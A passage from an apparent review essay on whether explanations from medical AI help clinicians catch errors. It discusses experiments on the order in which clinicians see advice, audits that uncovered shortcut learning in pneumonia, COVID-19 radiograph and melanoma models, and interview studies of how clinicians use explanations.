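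There are still good reasons to think the order matters. A physician who has written "pityriasis rosea" has something definite to compare with the AI's "Lyme disease", and a disagreement may send her back to the photograph. If she sees "Lyme disease" first, she may look for signs of it and find them. An explanation that names those signs makes them easier to find. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians resisted wrong advice when they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

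The order also affects how far other experiments apply to hospitals. The clinicians in the experiments by Hur, Panigutti, Festor and their colleagues all made a first judgment before they saw the software's output. Much hospital software gives its output first. A sepsis alarm, for example, often reaches a doctor before she has thought about sepsis. If making a first judgment does protect clinicians from the software's influence, these experiments make them look more independent than they would be on a ward.

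A hospital could require clinicians to enter a diagnosis before the software shows its own. Zewe describes a version in which the clinician enters a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. Xu and colleagues propose asking for a second human opinion whenever the AI substantially changes a clinician's assessment. Both would take time, and a hurried doctor could enter an arbitrary diagnosis to get past the first screen. Final accuracy was also equal in the two arrangements, so the benefit of requiring a first judgment is still unproven.

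### Specialists, individuals and learners

Studies outside dermatology compare clinicians who know a task well with those who do it less often. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, with or without marks on the image. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. Physicians were most accurate when the image was marked and the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Non-radiologists gained considerably more than radiologists.

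Non-specialists have more to gain from advice because they would miss more findings alone. But all of the advice was correct, as in the strep throat experiment, so the results don't show whether the non-specialists used the marks to check the diagnosis or only found the advice more persuasive with them. Radiologists who gained little may have been confident in their own correct diagnoses, or they may have discounted the advice.

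Clinicians in the same profession can also respond differently to the same explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's prediction, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The second reduction was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than with the prediction alone.

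Explanations may help some sonographers and harm others even when their average effect is close to zero. But when each sonographer reads a limited number of scans, a few would do worse by chance even if explanations had the same small effect on everyone. To distinguish real differences from chance, researchers would have to retest the same sonographers and see whether the same ones did worse with explanations again. If they did, a hospital could not predict a clinician's response from their job title and would need to measure it.

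*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki et al., 2023) found that explanations helped less experienced professionals learn about the field and helped others with cases they were unsure about. But for a significant group of participants, explanations encouraged confirmation bias and over-reliance and made the model more laborious to use. They also did little to help people understand the model's limitations.

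These findings are consistent if clinicians at different career stages use explanations for different purposes. Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". A junior doctor who learns from a correct explanation that salbutamol raises lactate is better prepared for her next patient. But she could also learn something false from a wrong explanation, and would then apply it even to patients for whom the software isn't running. Experienced staff face a different danger, because they have more settled beliefs for an explanation to confirm.

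### Better judgment or less acceptance

Knowledge of the task appears to help clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones, mostly by giving them an answer of their own. When GPT-4 gave only its answer, Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists accepted right diagnoses about 61 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Under the same assumption about unaided accuracy as before, Xu and colleagues' lay participants accepted roughly 78% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones when shown the answer alone, a gap of 33 points. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but specialists who can read a scan themselves would be expected to do better.

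Explanations did not widen the gap for either group. The radiologists' gap was practically the same with step-by-step reasoning, and the lay participants' gap was about 32 points with written explanations. So the radiologists' skill helped them judge the diagnosis, but there is no sign that it helped them notice from the reasoning that a diagnosis might be wrong.

On balance, the evidence suggests that clinicians with more years in practice or more familiarity with AI accept less advice in general. The clinicians in the antidepressant study are one example, and Xu and colleagues' physicians, who often left a correct diagnosis in second or third place, are another. If a hospital relies on senior staff to catch errors, those staff may therefore also ignore good advice.

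An experiment could separate better judgment from caution by first measuring each clinician's accuracy without advice, on a task where clinicians are right often enough that wrong advice could measurably lower their accuracy. It would then give them right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and record their final diagnoses. Until someone does this, hospitals have some reason to expect skilled clinicians to recognise bad advice, but little reason to expect explanations to help them do so.

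## Audits in which experts used explanations to find faulty models

A clinician at the bedside has only a few minutes to judge a recommendation for one patient, but someone deciding whether a hospital should use the system at all can take weeks, study hundreds of cases, and alter the inputs to see how the model responds. With that kind of time and access, researchers have used explanations to find serious faults in medical models, including some that looked accurate on ordinary tests.

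### A true pattern that would have been dangerous to follow

The best-known case is the link between asthma and a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared several methods of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

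One of the other methods produced rules that people could read, including one in which a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. This contradicts medical knowledge, but it was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

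Such a prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide on treatment. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is accurate as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. If a hospital reads 5% as "low risk" and sends them home, their risk rises to 20%. Testing the model on more past records would not expose the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records also had intensive care, so the dangerous pattern would improve the model's test results.

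The team could have repaired the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma input. They rejected the network because they had no way to find out what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, and the network might have recommended sending them home too. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could fix that by changing one number.

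### One graph for each input

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It calculates a patient's risk by adding up points:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few functions of two inputs.

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of death. The algorithm learns each function from the data, and the user sees it as a curve on a graph, with the input on the horizontal axis and the points on the vertical axis. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. An age of 82 adds 0.2 points and raises the risk to about 12%. A very low diastolic blood pressure can add another full point, which would raise the same patient's risk to about 27%.

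The model consists entirely of 46 graphs for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs, so the graphs show exactly how it calculates its predictions. It was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for the random forest.

The asthma graph shows a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. Anyone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can see the problem without examining individual patients. A chart of one patient's five largest contributions would show it only if the patient had asthma and asthma was one of the five.

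The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, mentions chest pain and heart disease, and says that the old team missed these patterns because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. The neural network had probably learned the patterns as well. Another graph had a strange shape because the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated all rates in that range as normal, and the database stored them as zero.

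An expert who finds a bad graph can delete or redraw it. The points on each graph average zero across the training patients, so deleting a graph leaves the average prediction unchanged. Monotonicity constraints can prevent some of these faults during training.

However, a graph can't show why a pattern exists, and experts can easily come up with reasons. Risk jumps at age 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest may reflect changes in activity and health insurance after retirement. It jumps again at 86, and they consider whether doctors treat very old patients differently or the jump is an accident of the model. These explanations are plausible but not established. The explanation for asthma has better support because the team knew where hospitals had sent those patients. For chest pain and lung disease, Caruana and colleagues recommend further investigation before anyone edits the model.

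The method also becomes laborious as models grow. A second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 graphs. An expert who spent a minute on each would need 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues did not attempt this in the paper. They instead presented the six largest contributions for each of three patients, which returns to explaining single cases and loses most of the advantages of viewing the whole model.

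The researchers, mostly computer scientists, interpreted the graphs themselves and did not test how many doctors would notice the asthma problem. The example therefore shows that a readable model can expose such a fault, but not how reliably physicians would catch it.

### Radiograph models that recognised the source of the image

In 2020, many teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 accurately on chest radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) doubted these results because the images of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore also predicted the diagnosis.

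The researchers trained networks in the same way, using 408 radiographs of patients with COVID-19, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 radiographs of patients without it from one American hospital. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others gave a similar result.

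The researchers used heatmaps only after this, to find out what the networks had learned. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the laterality marker (the letter on a radiograph that shows left or right), arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these.

Shortcuts are a common cause of incongruent explanations because training rewards any feature that predicts the label. A letter in a hospital's usual style may be easier to recognise than an infection that looks different in every patient. If the letter lies outside the lungs, a faithful heatmap will highlight something medically irrelevant. But this warning depends on the shortcut being outside the medically relevant area. If one source's images were slightly sharper, the network could detect the sharpness inside the lungs,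 and the heatmap would look sensible.

A highlighted marker only suggests that the model relies on it, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The marker more typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patient positioning differed between the two sources of images.

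They also trained a generative network, a program that creates images, to make radiographs without COVID-19 resemble those with it. The network made the lungs look denser, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The data therefore contained real signs of disease as well as shortcuts.

The Spanish test had already revealed that something was wrong, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that a test at another hospital is not enough to make explanations unnecessary. The difference in positioning also existed in the Spanish data, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore also account for some of the performance that the networks kept on the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of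 the disease.

The researchers who did this audit knew how the data had been collected and what to look for. They judged the heatmaps themselves and do not report using a panel of radiologists. Other networks have the same problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

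Researchers can find some shortcuts without explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness, and checks whether that property alone separates patients with COVID-19 from the others. The test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three, BIMCV, had supplied the COVID-19 images for the Spanish networks that failed on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues had paired those images with images of uninfected patients from another collection, which may have introduced the shortcuts. The method can miss shortcuts that involve properties it doesn't test.

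### Showing dermatologists what would change the answer

Heatmaps reveal little about how a classifier responds to colour, texture or lighting, because these have no location of their own. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), a later audit, therefore used generated images as the main explanation. It was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The details below come from the preprint.

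The researchers examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps for the public, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. Two more, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic work, and the fifth was modeled on the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Training rewarded images that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and produced the intended classification. An earlier version of the technique could change details that had no effect on the classifier, so the researchers altered it to discourage this. They did this for both ordinary photographs and dermoscopic ones, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper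 layers of the skin.

The researchers then discarded pairs that did not produce opposite answers, and dermatologists removed images with visible defects. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic ones, each redrawn for all five classifiers. Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years' experience, independently examined the pairs in random order without knowing which image was which. They chose the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma and described how the two differed, at first in their own words. Once each dermatologist had examined 100 pairs, the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list to speed up the work, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

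Suppose the original photograph shows a brown mole. If the "malignant" version has a darker mole and pinker skin around it, and many other pairs differ in the same way, the classifier probably treats both changes as signs of cancer. A dermatologist would also cite the darker mole, but the pinker skin may come from the lighting.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It nearly always shifted the output towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's judgement. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. Some classifiers also used the number of colours in a lesion or irregular pigment networks, much as dermatologists do.

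But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture, brown spots and pinkness, and the same feature often shifted their outputs in different directions. Pinker images shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. To check this, the researchers changed the colour of 20,260 photographs directly, without the generative model. The classifiers' outputs shifted in the directions the dermatologists' notes had suggested, so a different camera setting could change a diagnosis.

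Darker surrounding skin shifted the classifiers' predictions towards melanoma, most noticeably in the competition-style classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. Skin tone and lighting can both darken a picture, so it was unclear from the generated images which one caused the shift. Either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

The audit also provides direct evidence that the classifier most congruent with experts' judgment is not always the most accurate. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed real photographs more accurately.

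The explanations gave good reasons for some individual mistakes and bad reasons for others. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the research team would have taken a biopsy for the same reason. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it would have recognised if the lesion had been lighter and redder and the skin less hairy. A dermatologist could have caught ModelDerm's mistake from the explanation, but probably not Scanoma's.

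The number of times the dermatologists noted a feature is only a rough guide to its importance, because it also depends on how often the feature occurs, how readily the generative model changes it and how easily people notice it. The audit could miss patterns that have no name in dermatology or that people cannot see. Nobody knew in advance which faults the five classifiers had, so nobody can calculate what share the dermatologists found.

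### Faults that explanations miss

Researchers can measure that share by building models with known faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial signals into training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether three types of explanation would reveal the signal to a user who did not know what it was. The three types were feature attribution; concept activation, which measures how strongly a concept supplied by the user affects the output; and training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

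All three methods were ineffective when users did not already know about the artificial signal, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blur in the background. This is unsurprising for concept activation, because users must supply the concept to test and are unlikely to supply "blur" if they do not suspect one. Feature attribution also raised false alarms, indicating that models relied on artificial signals when they did not. An auditor who trusted it could therefore reject a sound model as well as approve a faulty one.

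*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. It measures how far the explanations of a model with such a signal differ from those of a model without one. This is useful for comparing explanation methods in a laboratory, but a hospital normally has only the model it is thinking of buying, and no clean copy to compare it with.

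Heatmaps can also locate disease poorly. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study in which Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. One group of radiologists outlined the disease on each image as a reference, and a second group marked the same images as a human benchmark. All seven methods located the disease less accurately than the second group.

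One measure for these images is the hit rate, which *MedicalPatchNet* defines as the share of images in which the single most highlighted point falls inside the expert's outline. Results on mammograms have been similarly modest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, scored 0.41 on a test of this kind. None of the 14 studies measured whether explanations changed what the people reading the mammograms did.

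A heatmap can score low either because it misrepresents a model that does rely on signs of the disease or because it accurately represents a model that relies on something else. Jin and colleagues object that comparing heatmaps with experts' outlines measures plausibility, and the comparison cannot distinguish these two cases. An auditor who sees colour beside the lung cannot tell them apart from the heatmap alone either, so swapping the markers was an important part of the COVID-19 study.

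Developers can reduce the ambiguity by designing the model around its explanation. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies small patches of a radiograph separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is part of the calculation, like the graphs for pneumonia. Its AUC on the ten conditions was 0.907, against 0.908 for a conventional network. The user still has to work out what in the patch mattered, and better generated images may help. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* created altered images of the retina that ophthalmology experts in a user study could hardly tell from real ones. The user study tested the images' realism and clinical content but did not ask the experts to find a faulty model.

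### Why an audit can find what a bedside doctor misses

The three successful audits differed in who looked for faults and what they already suspected:

| | Pneumonia model | COVID-19 networks | Skin classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked | The researchers | The researchers | Two dermatologists |
| What they saw | A graph for every input | Heatmaps and altered radiographs | 192 pairs of images per classifier |
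| Grounds for suspicion | The asthma rule from the 1990s | Separate data sources and poor results elsewhere | Weak results on new photographs, but no particular feature |
| Check on the finding | Knowledge of past treatment | Swapped markers | Changed colours |

An auditor who sees many cases can identify a faulty model much more reliably than a doctor who sees one. Suppose heatmaps highlight the laterality marker in 20% of images when a model relies on it and, because heatmaps are imprecise, in 5% when it does not. Suppose also that one model in ten relies on the marker. A doctor who sees a single highlighted marker should raise her estimate that the model is faulty from 10% to only about 31%, and even a faulty model would produce no highlighted marker in 80% of images. An auditor with 100 images would expect about 20 highlighted markers from a faulty model and 5 from a sound one, and would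 seldom confuse the two.

However, this works only if the auditor knows roughly how often a sound model produces the same kind of explanation. If the explanation method tends to highlight markers whatever the model does, as the false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' work suggest it might, then looking at more images only makes the auditor more confident in a wrong conclusion. Changing the marker and running the model again avoids this problem, because it tests the model directly. A doctor with a patient waiting could do this only if the software let her edit the input.

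Experts also find faults more easily when they already suspect them, although the skin audit found features that nobody had listed beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues' results do not contradict that finding, because their study did not test generated images of the kind used in the skin audit. A pair of these images can show a change in colour across the whole picture, and the dermatologists had been asked to describe any difference they saw. By contrast, the clinicians who saw heatmaps over bone in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to diagnose a patient, and they saw only three cases from the biased model.

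The skin audit was also slow. Each dermatologist had to examine 960 pairs of images, 192 for each classifier. A set of 20 took about half an hour, so the whole task took each dermatologist roughly 24 hours. Before that, each of the ten generative models had needed between a week and a month of computing. A regulator or a group of hospitals could do such an audit for an important product, but a single clinic probably could not, and it would have to repeat at least part of the work when the developer updated the model.

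These cases also don't show how often audits succeed. Researchers have more reason to publish an audit that found a striking fault than one that found nothing, and nobody can report a fault that everyone missed. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to give clinicians a mix of sound models and models with hidden faults, then count both the faults they found and the sound models they wrongly rejected.

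Audit findings can still help doctors at the bedside. A doctor who has read that a pneumonia program underestimates the risk for asthma patients only has to ask whether her patient has asthma, rather than discover the flaw from an explanation.

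## What clinicians say and what they do with systems in use

Doctors wanted medical software to explain its advice long before hospitals had machine learning. In *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they would demand of a program that advised on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians ranked the ability to explain advice first, above never making a wrong diagnosis. That ranking makes sense if explanations let doctors catch a program's mistakes, because they can then use a fallible program safely. The hope that explanations would expose mistakes was also more reasonable in 1981, when such programs applied written rules and could display them.

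Clinicians still ask for explanations. In a 2019 study, Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians who were familiar with AI-based tools. According to the summary in *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), the clinicians valued feature attributions because these drew attention to the relevant facts about a patient. They valued similar past cases less, since two patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was.

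In *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 physicians about an invented program that estimated the risk of a clot in the lung and recommended what to do next. Of these physicians, 88% preferred outputs with an explanation, but the method of explanation made no difference to what they intended to do. Physicians who understood an output better, and felt more able to explain it to a patient, also trusted it more. This doesn't show that the explanation caused the trust, because a physician comfortable with statistics might rate their understanding, ability to explain and trust highly whatever the display looks like.

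*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* notes that Diprose and colleagues never asked physicians to give up accuracy in return for an explanation. Two citizens' juries were given that choice in the paper's own study, and their answers differed starkly from the physicians' preference. The paper suggests that physicians may want explanations partly because they are accountable for their decisions and have to explain them to patients. A doctor could therefore have good reason to want an explanation even if it never helped her notice an error.

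Interviews are the best way to discover such motives. A clinician can describe what she looks for on a screen, what confuses her and why she would ignore a recommendation. An acceptance rate shows none of this. But she can't report how often she accepts wrong advice, because she doesn't notice when she does.

### Fuller explanations and more agreement

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, recorded both what clinicians said and how many errors they accepted. The participants worked in primary care and had no special knowledge of balance disorders. Each entered facts about invented patients into a program and then accepted or rejected its diagnosis, which was wrong for four of the eight patients. The researchers, not a model, had written all the diagnoses and explanations.

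Four participants saw a fuller explanation, which listed the medical history, symptoms and examination results that supported the diagnosis. Three saw only the examination results. Adding up the published results for each participant gives these totals:

| | Fuller explanation | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right diagnoses | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Accepted wrong diagnoses | 11 of 15 (73%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
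| Correct decisions | 16 of 28 (57%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

People who saw the fuller explanation accepted more of the diagnoses, both correct and incorrect, and the share of correct decisions hardly differed between the groups. On its own this is very weak evidence. Two people in one group and one in the other accepted every diagnosis they saw, so dividing the seven people differently could have reversed the result. Bussone and colleagues sensibly ran no statistical tests. The pattern matters more because much larger experiments, such as the one in which lay people judged photographs of moles, found something similar.

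The participants' comments help explain this. One participant who saw the fuller explanation said the program seemed to follow "the same system of decision-making that we use". Another would never have thought of the suggested diagnosis but reconsidered because the software proposed it. A participant who saw the shorter explanation concluded that the program ignored the patient's symptoms and history, and trusted it less. The program did no reasoning, but all of them drew conclusions about how it reasoned. They judged it by how closely the list on the screen resembled their own way of working, and the researchers could change that resemblance by adding or removing a few lines.

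Each diagnosis also came with a confidence figure, which was above 75% for half of the patients and below 30% for the others. Participants accepted 21 of the 26 diagnoses with high figures and 18 of the 26 with low ones. A diagnosis with a figure of 28% can still be the most likely of many, so accepting it was not necessarily careless. Even so, participants who say they want to know how certain a program is may not make much use of that information.

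### Importance scores that seem too simple

Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, including general practitioners, surgeons, radiologists and cancer specialists. They used a toy example to show the clinicians three kinds of explanation: a SHAP chart, a short set of weighted rules, and a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change to the patient's data that would have changed the prediction.

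The clinicians tended to prefer the chart because they could take it in at a glance, but some distrusted it because it was so simple. One asked, "Is it really then that simple?", and another found such scores almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Rules seemed more believable because they resembled the way doctors decide, although two of ten clinicians thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. One clinician objected that a counterfactual describes a different patient from the one who needs treatment.

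Clinicians' suspicion of importance scores is partly justified, because a SHAP chart gives lactate one number even when lactate's effect on the prediction depends heavily on the patient's age. But the chart looks equally simple whether the prediction is right or wrong, so distrusting it for its simplicity makes a clinician more cautious but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Röber and colleagues warn that a simple chart may feed confirmation bias when it matches a clinician's expectations, and that an experienced clinician may dismiss it altogether.

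These were 30-minute conversations with people who had agreed to discuss the subject, and nobody made a decision about a patient. They show that a popular display can seem implausible to some doctors, but not how many think so or whether they would still think so after using it for a month.

### Two explanations for one alert

A clinician normally sees one explanation and doesn't know that another method might have produced a different one. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units in five Australian states and territories, and showed them explanations from two methods. The interviews used a Queensland program that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. Each explanation consisted of the three inputs that had contributed most to the prediction.

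For one patient, the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm was first on one list and was not among the three inputs on the other. For another patient, the vital sign that triggered the alarm was on both lists but ranked differently. The alert was correct for both patients.

Two methods can disagree in this way without either being faulty, because they measure different things. Suppose a program uses a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level and heart rate. Without any of these values, it predicts a 10% risk. The patient's fast breathing alone would raise the prediction to 30%, and so would her low oxygen, but the two together raise it only to 34% because they largely reflect the same problem. Her fast heart rate adds 6 points in every combination, which brings the full prediction to 40%.

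One method is to hide a single input and measure how far the 40% prediction falls. Hiding the breathing rate lowers it only to 36%, because the oxygen level gives most of the same information. SHAP instead averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be revealed to the model. The breathing rate adds 20 points when it is revealed before the oxygen level and 4 points when it is revealed after, so its share is the average, 12 points.

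| Input | Fall when only this input is hidden | SHAP share |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 4 points | 12 points |
| Oxygen level | 4 points | 12 points |
| Heart rate | 6 points | 6 points |

Heart rate heads one list and comes last on the other, and both lists describe the model correctly.

Other methods add further sources of disagreement. LIME, another common one, makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and then looks for a simple weighted sum of the inputs that imitates the model near this patient. If f(z) is the model's prediction for an altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple formula's, LIME chooses the weights in g that minimise

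sum over all copies of closeness(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

usually with a limit on how many inputs the formula may use. The developer decides how quickly the closeness factor falls as a copy becomes less like the patient, and a different choice can change the ranking. Methods that calculate the effect of a very small change can differ even more. If the predicted risk stops rising above 30 breaths a minute and the patient takes 36, a small change has no effect, so breathing gets a score of zero even though it raised her risk a great deal.

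The Australian clinicians mostly did not mind the disagreement, as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and find out what was wrong with the patient. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions mattered more for their trust than accurate explanations. But 12 said that they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking, and three warned that ambiguous factors in an explanation could confuse them.

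Their tolerance is reasonable for this kind of advice. An alert mainly prompts a nurse or doctor to examine the patient, which will often settle whether something is wrong. When it does, the reason shown on the screen matters little. A recommendation to give a drug is harder to check this way. The same senior doctor would use such a program to decide which patients to see first, but said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

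When an alert appears, a clinician can't verify that it meets the condition of being accurate. Rahman and colleagues chose only patients for whom the program had been right, partly so that clinicians would not dismiss a correct alert because of a poor explanation. Their interviews therefore don't show what clinicians would do with two conflicting explanations of a false alarm. If staff disregard the conflict both when the alert is correct and when it is false, they are not using explanations to judge the alert.

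### Asking for reasons after a disagreement

Some clinicians would open an explanation only when a prediction differed from their own judgment. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 staff at an HIV service in South Carolina, including four physicians, three pharmacists and two social workers, tried a mock-up. It showed a patient's risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus, with a LIME chart of the reasons. One participant said she would look at the chart if the program rated a patient high risk and she did not. She would probably not bother "as long as my feeling looking at that individual patient matched".

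Wu and colleagues present this as a general feature of how clinicians use explanations, but they quote only that one participant for it. Interviews in another specialty give it some support. In *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (2025), experts said explanations were necessary because a physician and an algorithm can disagree, and one expected physicians to be hard to convince when an unexplained prediction went against clinical intuition. Two participants in that study considered explainability overrated.

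Doctors who read explanations only after a disagreement save time, but they miss the mistakes they share with the program. Suppose that a doctor and a program are each wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and that they give the same wrong answer for ten patients but otherwise err on different ones. They disagree about 20 patients, and the program is wrong about ten of those. The doctor will therefore read explanations for only ten of the program's 20 errors. She will also usually have an opinion to defend by the time she reads an explanation.

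The HIV staff instead wanted reasons so that they could decide what to do. "I need something to intervene on," said one, who could already see from the viral load that a patient was in trouble. The same person imagined a display that attributed part of a 67% risk to drug use and part to homelessness, so that a social worker could try to find the patient housing. Another would focus on transport if it accounted for half of the risk.

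It is natural to read percentages this way, but a LIME chart supports that reading no better than a SHAP chart does. The share for homelessness is not how much the risk would fall if the patient had a home. Homeless patients in the training data may also have had other difficulties that housing would not solve. A social worker should probably help the patient anyway, so the misreading may do no harm. But it could do harm if a clinic with little money chose between two kinds of help by comparing their percentages.

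Staff also needed basic details that the mock-up left out. It numbered visits instead of dating them, and one participant, seeing an entry about drug use in 2022, asked when the information was collected. A clinician can't check a reason against the patient in front of her without knowing how old the information is. Several participants considered housing, insurance and family support essential to their own predictions. They may often know about recent changes in these that the health records don't yet show.

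### Trust that grows from agreement

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) observed trust develop within about an hour. Five psychologists at a Danish online clinic tried a program that uses patients' questionnaires to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. For each of four invented patients, they formed their own judgment before seeing the program's suggestion, with charts of the factors for and against it.

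One patient feared bridges and heights but scored low on the questionnaires the psychologists usually relied on. The program suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and the chart showed that the main reason was the patient's "yes" to a question about having one. "Oh, didn't see that," said one psychologist. The explanation worked as its supporters hope, by pointing to a fact that the psychologist had overlooked and could confirm in the record within seconds.

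Another psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may lead clinicians to rely on a system sooner and encourage confirmation bias.

The psychologist's doubt was well founded, because the program had learned from the treatments that psychologists at the same clinic had chosen for 1,068 earlier patients. Its developers had also designed it to add up questionnaire answers much as the staff do, so one participant was describing the design when saying that the model "thinks the same way as a Screener does". The training therefore aimed for agreement with the staff, which reveals little about whether patients get better on the treatment. The program's balanced accuracy of 79% has the same limitation, since it measures how often the program matched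 the psychologists' choices.

The display of uncertainty was more useful. The software ran the model 100 times for each patient, randomly leaving out 5% of the model's internal signals each time, and drew the spread of the results as a shape, narrow when the runs agreed and wide when they didn't. Participants often mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly, and one said that a patient with overlapping shapes would need a review by the team. Such a display can help a clinician decide where to spend her time without explaining the prediction, but it can't reveal an error that all 100 runs share.

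The psychologists set firm limits on the program's role. They would let it help send clear cases on to an interview, but one objected to letting it turn patients away. All five regretted the absence of the patients' own written comments, which the program did not use and which might mention suicidal thoughts. These limits would reduce the harm from wrong advice even if nobody recognised the advice as wrong, because a psychologist would still interview every patient the program sent on.

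### Radiologists with unexplained results

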